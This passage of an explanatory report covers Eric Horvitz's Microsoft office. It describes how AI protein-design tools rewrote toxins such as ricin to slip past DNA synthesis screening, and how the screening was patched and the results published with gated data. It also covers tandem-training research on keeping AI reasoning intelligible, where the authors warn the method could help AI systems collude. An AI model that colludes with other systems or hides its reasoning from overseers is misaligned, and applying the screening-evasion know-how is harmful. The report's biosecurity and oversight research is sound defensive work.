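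In autumn 2023 Horvitz was organising a workshop on AI and biosecurity with three other scientists and wanted a concrete case to present to the participants. He asked Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxic protein, preserve its structure and get it past the screening. They generated thousands of versions of the toxin ricin on a computer. Twist and another large manufacturer, Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the versions through their screening software, which did not detect them.

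*The Paraphrase Project*, on Horvitz's website, lists the resulting technical report. The "Office of the Chief Scientific Officer" issued the report, which is dated 27 October 2023, so the office was using that name before the 2024 internships.

### A confidential repair

Some of the workshop's participants called the finding the first "zero day" for AI in biology. In cybersecurity, a zero day is a flaw unknown to the defenders. The usual response is to tell only the people who can fix it, and publish once they have. Horvitz followed this approach. He consulted Charlie Bell, the head of Microsoft's security business, shared the report with a few trusted contacts, some of them in government, and assembled a team from outside companies and nonprofits. Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, worked on detection.

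The team spent ten months testing the software and writing patches, according to Horvitz's Microsoft post *When AI Meets Biology*. He describes the whole project as confidential for two years, but the team released a preprint in December 2024, so the strictest secrecy probably lasted little more than a year.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the full results in *Science* on 2 October 2025, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The team had widened the test from ricin to 72 harmful proteins and produced about 76,000 designs, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The screening tools flagged nearly all the proteins in their natural form but missed many of the rewritten versions. After the repairs, they still missed about 3%. That figure seems to refer to the designs most likely to keep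 their original function, since those are the ones for which Wittmann and colleagues report much better detection.

How alarming the remaining 3% is depends on how many of those designs would work as proteins, which the study could not show because the team made none of them. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University called this an important limitation, since turning a sequence into a useful amount of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. He still thought society should take the risk seriously before AI made those steps easier. Diggans said at a press briefing that "close to zero" people had tried to order malicious proteins.

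Two later studies are mildly reassuring. One team made harmless stand-in proteins in the laboratory, and its results suggest that current design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and evades the patched screening software. The other study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026), tested whether the patched software would recognise rewritten proteins from fragments of their DNA. Two of the four screening tools did so reliably without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two.

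According to the 2026 paper, this is unlikely to last. Better design tools could produce working proteins that look nothing like the natural ones, which would make comparing sequences useless. Screeners would have to predict what a protein does, or use other evidence such as who is ordering and what else they have ordered, but nobody has such a system ready to deploy.

### Publishing without a recipe

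The team also had to decide how much to publish, because a full account would help anyone trying to repeat the method. It consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could check and extend the work, while others wanted most of it withheld.

*Science* accepted a compromise in which the paper is public, but researchers who want the sensitive data or code must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit. Applicants give their identity, employer and purpose, a committee of experts reviews each request, and those approved sign an agreement before they receive anything. The team gave the nonprofit an endowment to run the scheme permanently, copying the arrangement behind Horvitz's One Hundred Year Study on AI. Horvitz believes that no leading journal had formally endorsed this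 kind of tiered access before.

Only two of the paper's twelve authors, Wittmann and Horvitz, worked for Microsoft. That fits the impression from the office's job notices of a small staff that does much of its work through other people. The office's part is unusually clear because, in Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, Horvitz calls Wittmann a scientist "on my team" and Microsoft calls Horvitz the project lead. The effect is also clearer than that of the Laser studies, because outside companies changed their software. The claim that they did so "globally" is Horvitz's own.

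### From the project to a Senate bill

In June 2026 Microsoft backed compulsory DNA screening in the United States. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* supports the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced earlier that year.

Most screening is voluntary, and standards differ between manufacturers. Existing federal requirements cover only federally funded research. The bill would extend mandatory screening beyond such research, add compliance assessments, and give the government ways to enforce the requirements. It would also offer technical help, set up a "sandbox" for testing new approaches, and give the White House science office 90 days to review which agencies oversee biosecurity.

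Microsoft cites the Paraphrase Project as evidence that better screening is necessary and possible. This is the most visible case of the office's research informing a company position on legislation, though the post does not mention Horvitz or identify who decided to back the bill. The position was also fairly easy for Microsoft to take, because the new duties would fall on companies that make DNA, and Microsoft presents screening as a way to reduce the danger without slowing innovation.

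### The argument that people are losing track of AI

The same month, *Science* published an editorial by Horvitz and Robert West, a computer scientist at EPFL in Switzerland. They argued that AI was improving faster than people's understanding of it, and that time to keep it intelligible was running out.

TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* gives two reasons. AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, so people are less involved in making them and have fewer chances to learn how they work. At the same time, AI is getting better at modelling people, including their fears, their uncertainty and their need to belong. Horvitz and West warned that without "sustained efforts to keep AI intelligible", people might come to depend on systems they cannot govern or properly understand.

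The first reason is the stronger argument about oversight. A company could test an AI system thoroughly without understanding its inner workings, as people do with many drugs, but it would have trouble predicting failures that the tests did not cover. The second reason matters mainly if the system is used to influence people or does so unintentionally. Better models of human feelings could also make a system more useful to a patient or a pupil.

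*When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026), an early response on a personal blog, found the editorial "deeply unsettling". It treated the editorial's warning as a problem for practical philosophy, about human agency and responsibility as well as engineering, and did not dispute the evidence.

### Tandem training

Horvitz and West had already worked on a technical answer. In *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025), West, Anderson and colleagues tried to train a strong AI model to reason in a way a weaker one could follow.

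Intelligible reasoning is hard to define, so they used a practical test. A strong model's partial solution counts as intelligible if a weaker model can take over at a random point and continue without ruining the answer. They call this property handoff robustness.

They built the test into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts. Training changes the strong model, called the "senior", but leaves the weak one, the "junior", unchanged. The two write a single solution together, and a virtual coin toss before each word decides which model writes it.

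One of the test problems asks how many pounds of lettuce Julie bought if she spent $8 on green lettuce and $6 on red, at $2 a pound. Suppose the senior adds the two amounts to get $14 and the junior continues from there. If the senior has set out the sum plainly, the junior can probably divide by two and reach seven. If the junior can't follow an unfamiliar notation and gets the answer wrong, the senior's training ignores that attempt. Over many problems, the senior increasingly writes in ways the junior can continue.

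West and colleagues used 8,792 school maths problems and versions of Llama 2, a small model that was already old. The senior model had learned to put its arithmetic in special double brackets, which the junior model did not use. Before tandem training, the brackets appeared in 99% of the senior's answers, but they disappeared completely within 20 training updates. The senior kept using the brackets when the researchers trained it by the same method without the junior, so the pairing had caused the change.

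The senior's accuracy on the test problems fell from 39% at the start to 33% once the brackets disappeared, compared with 24% for the junior. It fell further with more training. West and colleagues mostly blame their simple learning method, since accuracy also fell when the senior trained alone, and two adjustments to the method greatly reduced the drop.

They also paired an English-speaking senior with juniors working in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian. The senior switched to the junior's language each time without being told which language to use, within 50 updates for German, French and Serbian and within 80 for Bulgarian.

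These experiments show that a model can drop a habit of expression that hinders its partner. The concern raised in the editorial is harder to address, because a future system might use ideas that no weaker partner could grasp in any notation. Tandem training could discourage such ideas, since a correct step that the junior couldn't understand would often lead to a failed answer. The junior was also a language model, and a person might not be able to follow reasoning that a weak model could continue. West and colleagues warn that the method could make reasoning more persuasive in undesirable contexts, or help AI systems collude.

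*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) later tested the method on harder problems. It used four sets of maths problems, including competition questions, and the two models alternated one step of reasoning at a time. With four attempts at each problem, a senior trained in the usual way kept 94.3% of its solo score when sharing the work, while the tandem-trained senior kept 99.8%. The gain is small, partly because the ordinary senior already worked well with the other model.

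The original paper came more from Microsoft Research than from Horvitz's office. West and his co-author Ashton Anderson did the work while on sabbatical at Microsoft Research's AI Frontiers group. Horvitz was one of four authors, and the paper does not list each author's contribution.

### The dispute over state AI laws

An adviser's independence is easiest to judge when his advice conflicts with his employer's interests. Horvitz seemed to give such advice in June 2025, but the first report of it was wrong.

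Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state laws regulating AI. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* relayed a *Financial Times* report of 18 June that lobbyists for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. According to AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI*, much of the lobbying went through Incompas, a trade association all four companies belong to, and none of them would comment.

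A few days later the Guardian reported that Horvitz had said the ban would "hold us back". It amended the story on 24 June and changed the headline to *Regulation ‘done properly’ can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist*. In the fuller quotation, from a meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, Horvitz used "hold us back" when describing what some officials were saying against regulation. He himself thought that guidance, regulation and controls could make the field go faster, and he wanted scientists to explain this to governments.

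The first version also quoted him as saying that bans on regulation could be "at odds with making good progress". The Guardian removed those words without explaining whether they were inaccurate or out of context. In the remaining remarks, he criticises the slogan "no regulation" and does not mention the state-law ban.

Microsoft declined to comment for the first version. In the second, Fred Humphries, its head of US government affairs, said the company wanted federal law to override state law on the safety and security of frontier models (the most advanced ones), while leaving states room to act in areas they had traditionally regulated. His position was narrower than the proposed ban, which covered AI systems and automated decisions in general. He objected to "50 conflicting approaches" but did not address the lobbying report.

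The Guardian still saw an "apparent contradiction" between Horvitz's position and the reported lobbying. There was some tension, since he was defending regulation while Microsoft reportedly backed a decade without state rules. But the two positions are compatible, because someone can favour regulation and want the federal government to write it. The episode shows that Horvitz would publicly support regulation at an awkward time for Microsoft, but it isn't evidence that he opposed the company on the law in question.

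### The company around the office

Microsoft's titles have become confusing. The Guardian's headline calls Horvitz the "chief scientist", as the press often did in 2020, but Jaime Teevan now has that title. Mustafa Suleyman runs a separate division called Microsoft AI.

Peter Lee took over the research labs from Horvitz in 2020 and later became president of Microsoft Science. His task was to use AI to speed up discovery in the physical, biological and medical sciences, which overlaps heavily with Horvitz's subjects. Lee also helped assess GPT-4 before its release, so Horvitz was not the only senior scientist giving the company an early view of it.

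Stiffler (2026), in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky to depart*, reports that Lee, the former head of Microsoft Research, announced his departure in the week of 1 October 2026. He plans to advise the Mercedes Formula 1 team on AI. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*, places Lee's exit in a wave of executive departures as Nadella focuses the company on business customers and cloud computing.

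Several parts of Microsoft have an interest in medical AI. In 2025 the company unveiled an AI diagnosis tool that it said was four times as accurate as a group of doctors and cost far less. Herrera mentions the tool in an account of Lee's career but does not credit it to Lee or Horvitz. It is hard to tell from this ratio how often the tool is right, because the same multiple could come from a low score or a high one.

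Horvitz's office survived at least some of these changes. The July 2026 biosecurity paper still lists the Office of the Chief Scientific Officer as an affiliation, and Horvitz was still Chief Scientific Officer in November.

Microsoft's description of Horvitz's work has narrowed since 2020 and no longer includes physics, sustainability or economics. The work of 2025 and 2026 fits the shorter list, but the new description is weak evidence that his duties have changed. The 2020 list described what a new office hoped to cover, and the current one may simply list what he is best known for. If he also advises Microsoft's leaders on physics or energy, that advice would probably stay inside the company.
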